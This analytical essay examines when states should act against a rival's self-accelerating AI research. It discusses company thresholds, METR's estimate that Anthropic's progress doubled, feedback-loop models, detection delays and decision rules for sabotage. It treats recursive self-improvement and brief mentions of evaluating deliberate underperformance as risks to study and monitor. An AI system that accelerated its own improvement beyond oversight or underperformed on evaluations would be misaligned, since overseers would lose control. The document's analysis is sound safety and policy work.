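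The critic's main complaint was that this threshold applies too late. OpenAI did not define "several months". If it means six, then working at five times the ordinary pace would produce as much progress as 30 months without AI acceleration, which the critic rounds up to about three years. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI would get through six generations of models, each as big a step as o1 to o3, before the threshold applied. If "several" means three, the figures are 15 months and three generations.

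Neither figure includes the progress made while the pace was rising. If the pace rose steadily from normal to five times normal over a year, it would average three times normal, and that year would add another 36 months' worth of progress at the normal pace. The critic also doubted that the pace would stop rising at five times normal.

OpenAI has a reason to insist on several months. A single quick release might come from luck, or from a company that had been holding a model back, and a halt would be a drastic response to a false alarm. But a real feedback loop would be running during those months.

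The critic found the other test no better, because the danger has already arrived by the time a model outperforms the best human researchers, and OpenAI never explained how it would measure such a model. The generational test is also hard to measure, since there is no definition of a generational improvement and no way to compare one release with another. Epoch AI estimates that training algorithms double in efficiency every 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range on what the critic calls the best-measured trend. The critic argued that a fivefold acceleration might already lie within the uncertainty. That seems overstated for this trend, where the range is only threefold. It is more plausible for improvements made after the main training run, which have driven most recent gains and which researchers measure less precisely.

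The critic also objected that OpenAI judges itself. For its GPT-5.5 model, the company listed outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance on tests, but none for self-improvement. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for this, including that the change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm and that OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the competitor's. The critic still regarded the clause as an escape hatch, and OpenAI itself decides whether the change would raise the risk.

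As a replacement, the critic proposed that OpenAI should halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. A good researcher needs roughly two months to write a paper that a leading AI conference would accept. The critic admitted that the number was somewhat arbitrary and cared more about having a concrete commitment in advance. With the horizon doubling about every three and a half months, companies would have roughly two years to prepare.

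This proposal is much clearer than OpenAI's text, and it gives the decision to someone else, but it is still open to all three kinds of mistake. "Two months" could mean about 340 hours of office work or about 1,460 hours by the clock. These differ by a factor of more than four, or some seven months at the critic's doubling rate. The level also depends on a forecast that the horizon will double about seven times, at a constant rate, during the two years of preparation. The feared event would make that forecast wrong. If automated AI research made the horizon double twice as fast, only one year would be left.

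The time horizon may be the weakest part of the threshold. Long tasks with a clear measure of success do not test whether a model can choose what to work on, which is most of what people still contribute to AI research. The horizon is also hard to measure at that length, because evaluators would need tasks that take months and a reliable idea of how long people would spend on them. METR researchers reported that measurement is getting worse in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). They drew on evaluations of public models, but a halt would have to depend on unreleased ones, and foreign rivals are unlikely to hand those over for testing.

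### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amendment to the *Form S-1* for its share sale that it had met its threshold for automated research. The company explained that it had relied on its expectations for later models and on how fast its work was advancing overall, and not on the behaviour of the models it already had. The day before, it had published the system card (the technical and safety documentation) for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the system card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research.

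People with good access to the evidence had disagreed for months about whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not. METR later estimated the company's speed-up at about a factor of two, with wide uncertainty, so the 0.03 gap between 1.97 and two means very little. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

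Allowing for expected progress helps because observed progress shows up late. Benchmark results describe finished models, and the research behind those models happened earlier. Anthropic warned investors on 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred, and a week later it added that this had already happened. If the pace has doubled, each month spent confirming it allows two months' worth of progress at the earlier pace. A company that acts on its forecasts can start tightening security before the stronger models exist.

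Outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing. According to Zinner, the filing gives neither a size nor a date for the expected speed-up and does not identify the models that would bring it about. A trigger that depends on such a forecast gives the forecaster a great deal of discretion. Under the same wording, Anthropic could probably have defended a declaration in August, or none before 2027.

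Declaring the crossing early carried little risk for Anthropic, because its policy doesn't automatically require a pause at the threshold. If its forecast proves wrong, the company will have spent money on security and monitoring that it would probably want anyway. It was still "evaluating the implications" of the crossing when it announced it. A state that declared a rival's crossing on the same basis would have to decide whether to sabotage work that, by the state's own account, was not yet dangerous. The rival might have had no way to avoid this, because it could not know where a threshold based on the state's secret forecast lay.

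If a state waited for observed progress instead, it would at least be accusing its rival of something that had happened. But it would learn that the threshold had been crossed later than its rival did, and even Anthropic, with all its own data, has noticed an acceleration only afterwards.

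## How much time would a fast feedback loop leave for a response?

A state that waits to see a rival's AI research speed up will respond late. How much the delay matters depends on how fast the research moves in the meantime, and participants in the MAIM debate disagree widely about that speed.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to his critique, David Abecassis of MIRI thinks an intelligence recursion could finish in days to weeks, which would leave other states no time to react and make a red line drawn at a recursion useless. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which they considered plenty of time for sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues imagined an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies made AI research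 only ten times faster overall, they wrote, a decade of development would fit into a year.

The time available also depends on how far AI is from superintelligence when a recursion starts. At ten times the ordinary pace, ten years of progress take a year, but one year of progress takes about five weeks. Fitting ten years into two weeks would require about 260 times the ordinary pace. So Abecassis could be right because the loop is very fast, or because any AI that can do research alone is already close to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a recursion might start too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line. They suggest that states could then use inspections to enforce earlier lines with wider safety margins.

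### What decides the speed of the loop

Each improvement to an AI system makes the automated researchers more productive, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries, so the next improvement takes more work. The loop accelerates if the gain in productivity outweighs the added difficulty.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers a company in which AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed, so that only the software improves. Its co-authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and in one set of tests models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day. At that rate OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten,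 provided that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models.

Two numbers, λ and β, determine whether this workforce keeps accelerating. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, and doubling the quality of the software makes further progress harder by a factor of 2^β. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling software quality also doubles the company's effective number of researchers, so each doubling of quality multiplies the pace by 2^(λ−β). The pace rises if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* from historical data on three areas of AI research and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9.

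The averages of those estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. At those values, each doubling of software quality makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today about 17 months after full automation. By the same formula, the pace would double after about nine and a half months and reach tenfold about seven and a half months later.

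These figures fit the "months to years" of Hendrycks and Khoja, but the inputs are uncertain. The 4.5 months is the fast end of Epoch AI's range for training algorithms. With the slow end, 14.3 months, the tenfold pace would arrive after about four and a half years. For two of the three research areas, the 90% interval for *r* also includes values below 1, at which the loop would fade. Computing power grew alongside the number of researchers in the historical data, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from computing power, which would make *r* lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them could make *r* higher. The formula also breaks down eventually, because it predicts infinitely many doublings in the two months after month 17.

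Computing power might slow the feedback loop because researchers need it to test their ideas. If ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, automated researchers would need ever bigger experiments, and with a fixed stock of chips they would soon be waiting for chips to run them on. The limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not set off an explosion in that case. Chan and colleagues do not know whether experiments have to grow in this way, since researchers already extrapolate from small tests to large models and may get better at it.

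A leading model's training run can last three months or more, so a recursion that finished within weeks could not include a new one. Developers can keep improving an existing model with cheaper additional training, but it is unclear how much they would gain. Training time is therefore a good reason, though not a decisive one, to doubt the "days to weeks" scenario.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines the losses and the rising difficulty in a single condition. The loop amplifies itself when

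R_AI = χ*a*/σ > 1

In this formula, *a* is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research if nothing limits it. The fraction χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, integration, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R_AI is above 1, a small improvement leads to a bigger one in the next development cycle, and when it is below 1, the effect dies away.

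One of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios keeps *a* at 3 throughout. At the start, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, so R_AI is 0.75 and the loop does not sustain itself. A fifth of the way along his capability scale, χ has risen to 0.88 because AI contributions pass into new systems more smoothly. Progress has also become harder, with σ at 2.5, but R_AI is 1.06, so the loop now sustains itself. Rising difficulty later pushes R_AI back below 1, but the AI remains permanently ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

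The loop can cross this boundary while people are still involved. A company can have a high χ if its staff review AI contributions efficiently, and using autonomous agents doesn't guarantee a high χ, because their work may fail the company's tests. A loop could therefore become self-sustaining before research is "fully autonomous", the threshold Hendrycks and Khoja use.

Outsiders may also be unable to tell when a loop starts amplifying itself. In Burtsev's basic model, a company that hires more people or buys more chips progresses faster without changing R_AI, so rapid progress does not show that the loop has passed the boundary. A loop that has just passed it looks like ordinary acceleration. But the length of the development cycle limits how fast the loop can run. If R_AI is 2 and an improvement takes six months to return as better research, its effect can at most double every six months,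 however much the company spends.

The pace depends heavily on *a*, which nobody has measured. Burtsev fixed the cycle at half a year and marked points on his scale for AI with broad human-level competence and for superintelligence. Getting from the first to the second takes 72 years without feedback, about 12 years if *a* is 3, under three years if *a* is 6, and less than half a year if *a* is 15. He offers these figures to demonstrate the mechanism, not as forecasts, and the 72-year figure follows from his assumptions about how quickly progress gets harder. Shortages of chips and electricity could make the transition take longer.

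Burtsev also shows that several laboratories, each with R_AI below 1, can together form a self-amplifying loop if they pick up one another's advances quickly enough. A state that applied its red line to each project separately would miss such a loop, and sabotaging one laboratory might not stop it.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence on how fast research already runs with AI's help. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

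The twofold estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the company's scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes roughly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Other defensible ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts how well the estimate applies to messier work.

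METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. Its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up is much less certain, and it applies only to the current pace, because other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Progress can also speed up without a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and it seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People developed that technique, but a foreign observer who saw only the benchmark curve could easily have mistaken the acceleration for a result of AI automating research.

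Even the evidence that Anthropic redacted would not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain what it meant.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), one of Chan's co-authors, considers what the assessment implies for the feedback loop after full automation. He divides the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. On the second, Anthropic has already gained about a twofold speed-up without running short of computing power, which rules out the strongest bottleneck theories some economists hold. But computing power could still become a constraint later, and some algorithms may work only in models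 too big to train on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson concludes that AI will automate research sooner than he expected but that an explosion afterwards is "far from inevitable".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts more weight on METR's finding of no visible bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns, and thinks full recursive self-improvement (RSI) may be less than a year away. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. METR's finding covers only about the next year, according to Lorica, so it does not contradict Davidson, whose bottlenecks would appear later.

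### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happen on schedule, they would be less than a year apart.

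The group estimated these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment without further acceleration points to a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Among the runs of the group's main model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027. The model had not predicted that figure, and the group has only preliminary ideas about why.

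Its earlier updates show how unstable such dates are. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an easier milestone, a fully automated programmer, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the three forecasters had barely changed their forecasts and felt somewhat more confident in them. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, then gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, a government that had planned around that forecast would have had to shorten its schedule by a year or more.

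METR's report was the largest influence on the November forecast, and Davidson, Cotra and Mowshowitz were also responding to it. Because all four rely on the same assessment of one company, their agreement that automation is coming sooner is much weaker evidence than four independent findings would be.

### From crossing to response

The reaction lag is the time from when a threshold is crossed to an effective response. It consists of the time a state needs to detect the crossing, decide what to do, and act.

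Detection is the hardest part to shorten. Jason Ross Arnold, in the AI Frontiers essay on observability, argues that states can count a rival's chips and datacentres but that these are poor guides to its progress. Better algorithms, model designs and uses of data may matter as much, and they cannot be seen by satellite. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it needed far less money and infrastructure than comparable American models. Progress may also come in spurts too quick for spies to report. Many laboratories on many sites are harder to watch than one, and a state that fears sabotage has a strong reason to spread false information about its progress.

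In one of Arnold's scenarios, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and attacks. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design until it is too late to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM causes the problem, but it does not make detection any faster.

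Anthropic's case suggests how long detection can take even when the company cooperates. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models of 15 July, nearly four months earlier, might already have crossed the company's threshold. In between, the public had only Anthropic's August figure of less than two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that Anthropic also called it plausible in the private version that the true figure exceeded two. A standing team of inspectors would presumably work faster than METR, which had to start from scratch, and a foreign intelligence service would probably be slower.

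The time needed for the decision is harder to estimate because no government has yet had to make one like it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that spying on rivals and preparing cyberattacks are routine work for the relevant agencies, so a state would not start from nothing. Its leaders would still have to trust the evidence enough to risk a war. Arnold describes their choice as one between waiting for clearer information and attacking while the rival can still be stopped, and he expects the fear of a fast loop to push them towards attacking. In a crisis, this fear could lead them to decide quickly and wrongly.

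The response also takes time, and the gradual escalation that makes MAIM safer makes it slower. A state that begins with covert interference has to see whether it worked before trying something harsher. If each of the four steps on the ladder took a month to carry out and judge, the ladder would take four months after the decision. Hendrycks and Khoja note that states could block supplies of advanced chips for months or years, but this would hardly slow the loop Chan and colleagues describe, which improves software on chips the company already has.

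### What a four-month lag costs

Lags are easiest to compare in ordinary-pace months, the calendar months that the same progress would have taken without AI acceleration. If AI speeds up research by a constant factor, the rival's progress during a lag is the lag multiplied by that factor. Suppose the whole response takes four months, an illustrative figure that is about as long as the gap between mid-July and METR's report but adds no time for deciding or acting. If AI makes research twice as fast, the rival gains 8 ordinary-pace months of progress before the response takes effect. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the rival gains 40.

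If research is speeding up, the total progress over a period is the sum of the speeds during it. Suppose research starts at twice the ordinary pace and the pace doubles every two months, reaching eight times the ordinary pace after four months. After *t* months the speed is 2 × 2^(*t*/2), and adding this up over four months gives (4/ln 2) × (2² − 1), or about 17 months of progress at the ordinary pace.

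| Reaction lag | Steady twofold speed | Starts twofold, doubles every two months | Steady tenfold speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| 4 months | 8 | 17 | 40 |
| 8 months | 16 | 87 | 80 |

*Progress the rival makes before the response takes effect, in ordinary-pace months.*

A doubling every two months is pessimistic, because in the formula that Chan and colleagues use, the pace takes about seven months to rise from twofold to eightfold. The starting point of twofold is also uncertain. At METR's lower figure of 1.4, a rival holding a steady pace would make only 5.6 months of ordinary progress during a four-month lag. These multiples are a rough measure, because a rival that progresses twice as fast on well-specified tasks may not be twice as fast at developing whatever the deterring state fears.

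That state should subtract its own progress from the rival's to see how much further ahead the rival gets. If it advances at the ordinary pace during the four months, the gap grows by 4 months in the steady twofold case, 13 in the accelerating case and 36 in the tenfold case. If the United States and China are only months apart, as Wildeford and Delaney argued, a 4-month change is within the range that already separates them, while a 13-month change would create a much larger lead. Sabotage would not automatically close the gap, because the rival would keep what its researchers had learned.

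How far AI research advances during a response lag also depends on when the lag begins. Under Chan and colleagues' formula, a four-month lag starting at full automation would allow about 4.5 months' worth of ordinary-pace progress, because the pace would have barely begun to rise. If the lag ended just as the pace reached tenfold, about 17 months after full automation, it would allow about 21 months' worth. A state that noticed the recursion at its start would therefore face less than a quarter as much progress during its lag as one that noticed a year later, even if it responded no faster.

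## How early is early enough?

An earlier threshold makes a state more likely to act against a harmless project and less likely to leave a dangerous one alone. Anyone who picks a threshold is therefore judging, usually without saying so, how bad each mistake would be. Simple arithmetic makes that judgment explicit.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *F* be the loss from acting against a harmless project, *M* the loss from missing a dangerous one, and *p* the chance that the project is dangerous. Suppose for now that the state has to choose today, that acting always stops the project, and that stopping a dangerous project causes negligible loss.

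If the state acts, it loses *F* whenever the project was harmless, so its average loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it holds back, it loses *M* whenever the project was dangerous, so its average loss is *pM*. Acting is better when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *M*) > *F*, and so

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If the harm from hitting a harmless project (*F*) equals the harm from missing a dangerous one (*M*), the state should act once danger is more likely than not. If *M* is nine times *F*, it should act whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. But a state that acted every time the chance just passed 10% would hit a harmless project about nine times out of ten. Someone who finds this unacceptable probably thinks *F* is bigger than they first allowed. An attack on a datacentre could start a war between nuclear powers, in which case *F* might not be much smaller than *M*.

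Sabotage can also fail. If it stops the project with probability *s*, the cut-off becomes *F*/(*F* + *sM*). With *M* = 9*F* and *s* = 0.5, the cut-off is about 18% instead of 10%. If the state incurs *F* whether or not the project was dangerous, because even a justified attack has harmful consequences, the cut-off rises further to about 22%.

Milder responses are worth using at a much lower chance of danger. Suppose covert interference against a harmless project is a tenth as bad as attacking it, but has only a 30% chance of stopping a dangerous one. With the same *M*, interference is worth doing once the chance of danger passes about 4%. So a state with one consistent set of beliefs can want an early threshold for interference and a much later one for bombing.

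### What a delay can buy

States can often put a decision off. Suppose that the state can wait for one period, perhaps a few months, and that by the end it will know for certain whether the project is dangerous. If the project is harmless, waiting costs nothing. If it is dangerous, there is some chance *q* that the feedback loop has already run by the time the truth comes out, and the state then suffers the full loss *M*. Otherwise it acts in time. The average loss from waiting is *pqM*, so waiting is better than acting now when

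*pqM* < (1 − *p*)*F*

If *M* = 9*F* again and the chance of danger is 20%, the expected loss is 0.8*F* from acting now, 1.8*F* from never acting, and 1.8*F* times *q* from waiting. Waiting is therefore best as long as *q* is below 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

Rearranging the same condition shows that the state should stop waiting when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *qM*). This is the earlier rule with *M* multiplied by *q*, the chance that waiting turns out to be fatal.

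| Chance that the loop runs during the wait | Act now if danger is likelier than this, *M* = 9*F* | Act now if danger is likelier than this, *M* = 99*F* |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 25% | 31% | 4% |
| 10% | 53% | 9% |

One official might think that the loop would certainly run during the wait and that missing it would be nine times worse than a false alarm. Another might think that the loop is slow and that missing it would be 99 times worse than a false alarm. They would act at nearly the same threshold, 10% and 9%, despite disagreeing about how fast the loop is and how bad it would be to miss it.

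The speed of the loop and the reaction lag both affect *q*. The other assumption, that waiting reveals the truth, is optimistic. If waiting settles the matter only half the time, and the state acts whenever it is still unsure, the highest tolerable *q* in the worked example falls from 0.44 to 0.22. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could not determine what much of it meant, so a foreign government should probably expect a few months of spying to settle the matter less than half the time.

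### Option value

Economists call the gain from being able to wait quasi-option value, often shortened to option value. In the worked example, if *q* is 0.2, waiting leads to an average loss of 0.36*F*, compared with 0.8*F* for the best choice available today, so the quasi-option value is 0.44*F*. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and to Claude Henry, who published on it the same year.

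The OECD handbook *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* uses the example of a forest that a government could clear for farming. Once cleared, the old forest can't be restored. If the government waits for one period, it finds out whether the forest holds something valuable, such as useful genetic information. Keeping the forest is then worth 320 in total if it does and 60 if it doesn't, and clearing it after the wait is worth 140.

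Suppose the odds are even and clearing the forest today is worth 200. A government that has to decide today clears it, because keeping the forest for good is worth only 190 on average. A government that can wait keeps the forest if it proves valuable and clears it otherwise, for an average of 230. Waiting is worth 30 more than clearing at once, even though the forest is the same in both cases.

Two conditions must hold for this to be a good argument for delaying a red line, or at least an attack, which can't be undone. The forest meets both, but a rival's AI project may not.

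Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning", in which information about the consequences arrives safely with time, whether or not anyone goes ahead. With automated research, however, a state that waits for the clearest evidence is relying on its rival to run the dangerous experiment.

The other condition is that only one of the choices is irreversible. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explained why this often fails for pollution. Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait, but some of the damage from pollution is permanent too, which is a reason to act early. Pommeret and Prieur describe the same opposing effects in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*. Pindyck also reports the economist Charles Kolstad's result that if cutting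 emissions involves no unrecoverable cost, the prospect of faster learning means polluting less now. Once some of the cost is unrecoverable, uncertainty could lead to either more or less pollution now.

In Pindyck's own model, uncertainty favours waiting. The harm done by each unit of pollution drifts up and down at random, and the government can pay a fixed sum per unit to end emissions. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it should pay as soon as the expected harm equals the cost. Pindyck finds that it should wait until the expected harm is γ/(γ − 1) times the cost, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as the future gets less predictable. With a discount rate of 4% a year and no upward trend in the harm, this factor is 2 if volatility is 20% a year and about 3.7 if it is 40%.

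That result doesn't carry over to AI. A government in Pindyck's model that waits another year suffers roughly another year's pollution, and can still act the next year at the same price. A state facing a fast loop might lose the chance to act, because the rival has become too strong or has moved its chips somewhere sabotage can't reach. Waiting has no option value if the option expires in the meantime. Since both an attack and a recursion may be irreversible, the state has to compare *pqM* with (1 − *p*)*F*, and the answer depends on the numbers.

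There is another way to learn, which is to pause development and study safety in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at nearly everything. A month's pause is worth taking when

*mA* > *w*

Here *m* is the protection that a month of safety research adds, *A* is the future danger that this protection would reduce, and *w* is the danger of pausing for a month with the current model in use. Early on, *A* is large and *w* is small. Late in the period, most of the danger has either passed or already comes from the current model, so a pause does little good.

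Gan's main scenario lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A one-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual level, lowers that chance by about three percentage points, but by month 16 a pause raises it. A twelve-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power moved to safety research, lowers the chance to 15%, and no later start does better. But if stronger models triple the yield of safety research and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to pause is about month nine, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by three points more than pausing at the start.

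So the case for pausing early holds up under a fair number of changes to the model, and starting too early does little harm in the model. However, the 75% and the 18 months are judgments by the AI Futures Project, and Gan uses them as a scenario without claiming that they are estimates. The model also assumes that the danger is real, while a state choosing a threshold is still trying to find out whether it is.

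### How late will the alarm be?

Information about a rival usually arrives month by month, most of it ambiguous, and someone has to decide when it justifies raising an alarm. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. They developed the theory partly for quality control in factories, where a machine drifts out of adjustment at an unknown moment and the inspector wants to notice quickly without constantly stopping the line needlessly.

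*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the standard methods. The best known, CUSUM, scores each new observation by the logarithm of how much more likely it would be after the change than before. The inspector keeps a running total of the scores, resets it to zero whenever it goes negative, and raises the alarm when it passes a fixed limit. The scores tend to lower the total before the change and raise it afterwards.

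Lowering the limit makes the alarm sound sooner but causes more false alarms. In one example, the change comes at the 500th observation and is too small to see by eye. With a limit of 2, the alarm sounds 60 observations after the change. A limit of 1 would have been quicker but would also have set off a false alarm at observation 112.

As false alarms become rare, the average delay of the best methods approaches

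delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / (information gained per month)

No method can do better than this in the long run. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the reasoning for the problem of noticing when a language model starts making things up. Each observation after the change adds a certain amount of evidence on average, and the observer must collect a fixed total before stopping to keep false alarms as rare as required. The delay is that total divided by the average evidence per observation.

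Suppose a state tracks one monthly indicator whose average jumps by one standard deviation when a recursion begins. This gives the state 0.5 units of information a month. If it accepts one false alarm every ten years, or 120 months, the delay in detecting the recursion is ln(120)/0.5, or about 9.6 months. If it accepts one every two years, the delay is about 6.4 months. Accepting five times as many false alarms therefore shortens the delay by only about three months.

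Better information helps much more, because the amount gained grows with the square of the jump.

| Size of the jump in the monthly indicator | Information per month | Delay, one false alarm in two years | Delay, one false alarm in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 0.125 | 25 months | 38 months |
| One standard deviation | 0.5 | 6.4 months | 9.6 months |
| Two standard deviations | 2 | 1.6 months | 2.4 months |

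A state that fears acting too late would do better to improve its spying or bargain for inspections than to make its alarm more sensitive.

A longer delay also raises *q*. If a dangerous loop has a 5% chance each month of getting beyond reach, it has a 28% chance of doing so during a 6.4-month delay and a 39% chance during a 9.6-month delay. Both are below the 44% in the worked example, so waiting for the alarm is defensible. At 10% a month, the chances are 49% and 64%, and waiting is the wrong choice with either setting.

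These delay estimates are rough and probably too low. The formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. It also assumes that the observer knows what the data look like before and after the change, and nobody has data from a recursion. Xie and colleagues describe methods that search over many possible patterns at once, but somebody still has to specify the patterns. AI research has also been automating gradually, so the baseline keeps shifting. A rival that wants to hide its work will also try to make its indicators look ordinary.

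One method in the survey, proposed by the Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev, is to keep a running estimate of the probability that the change has already happened and raise the alarm when it passes a set level. This amounts to applying the decision rule, *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*), every month. If the change is equally likely to come in any month, no other method detects it sooner on average for the same chance of a false alarm. But people who want few false alarms set the level high, perhaps at 90% or 95%, whereas a government that thinks missing a recursion is nine times worse than a false alarm should act at 10%. An intelligence agency that reports only what it is confident about will report far too late for such a government.

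### Moving the line back

A state that can't detect violations faster can set its threshold earlier, so that a rival who crosses it still has a long way to go. MIRI proposed the most drastic version, in which states would deter advanced AI development altogether and set the threshold at the production of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power that leading models require. MIRI later included a similar idea in a draft international agreement.

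This is attractive because outsiders can see these things. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. It sells about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, so a new chip factory is hard to hide. Large datacentres are hard to hide too. In the terms used above, the state gains more information per month, and *q* shrinks because a rival that has only built a chip factory is still far from a recursion.

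MIRI accepts that this would delay some of the other benefits of advanced AI. That delay raises *F*, and an early threshold also lowers *p*, because nearly everyone who crosses it has harmless plans. If one in a hundred projects above a computing limit would end in a dangerous recursion, acting against them all makes sense only if missing that one is at least 99 times as bad as stopping a harmless one. Some people at MIRI would surely say it is far worse than that, but a government that expects AI to drive its economy might disagree.

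A threshold set at new chip factories is also late in one respect, because the chips already exist. The feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe runs on software improvements alone, so banning new factories would not affect it unless states also controlled the datacentres now in operation.

Even a computing limit depends on a guess about how fast AI will improve. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a July 2026 paper, estimates that inspectors could probably find hidden stocks above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip) if the owner wasn't actively concealing them. A pause therefore looks enforceable only while dangerous training needs more chips than that. If it needs 100,000 today, the requirement would fall to 10,000 in 15 months to four years at the rates of improvement that Epoch AI estimates for training algorithms. Active concealment would make a pause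 unenforceable sooner.

### Breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran offers another way to choose a margin. It aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having a bomb. Arms controllers call this margin the breakout time, the time a capable actor would need to get from the permitted level to the dangerous one. In September 2026 one advocate of an AI pause suggested setting the threshold the same way, at the level of AI that would leave a skilled and well-funded team two to three years away from either fully autonomous self-improvement or AI that could carry out biological attacks.

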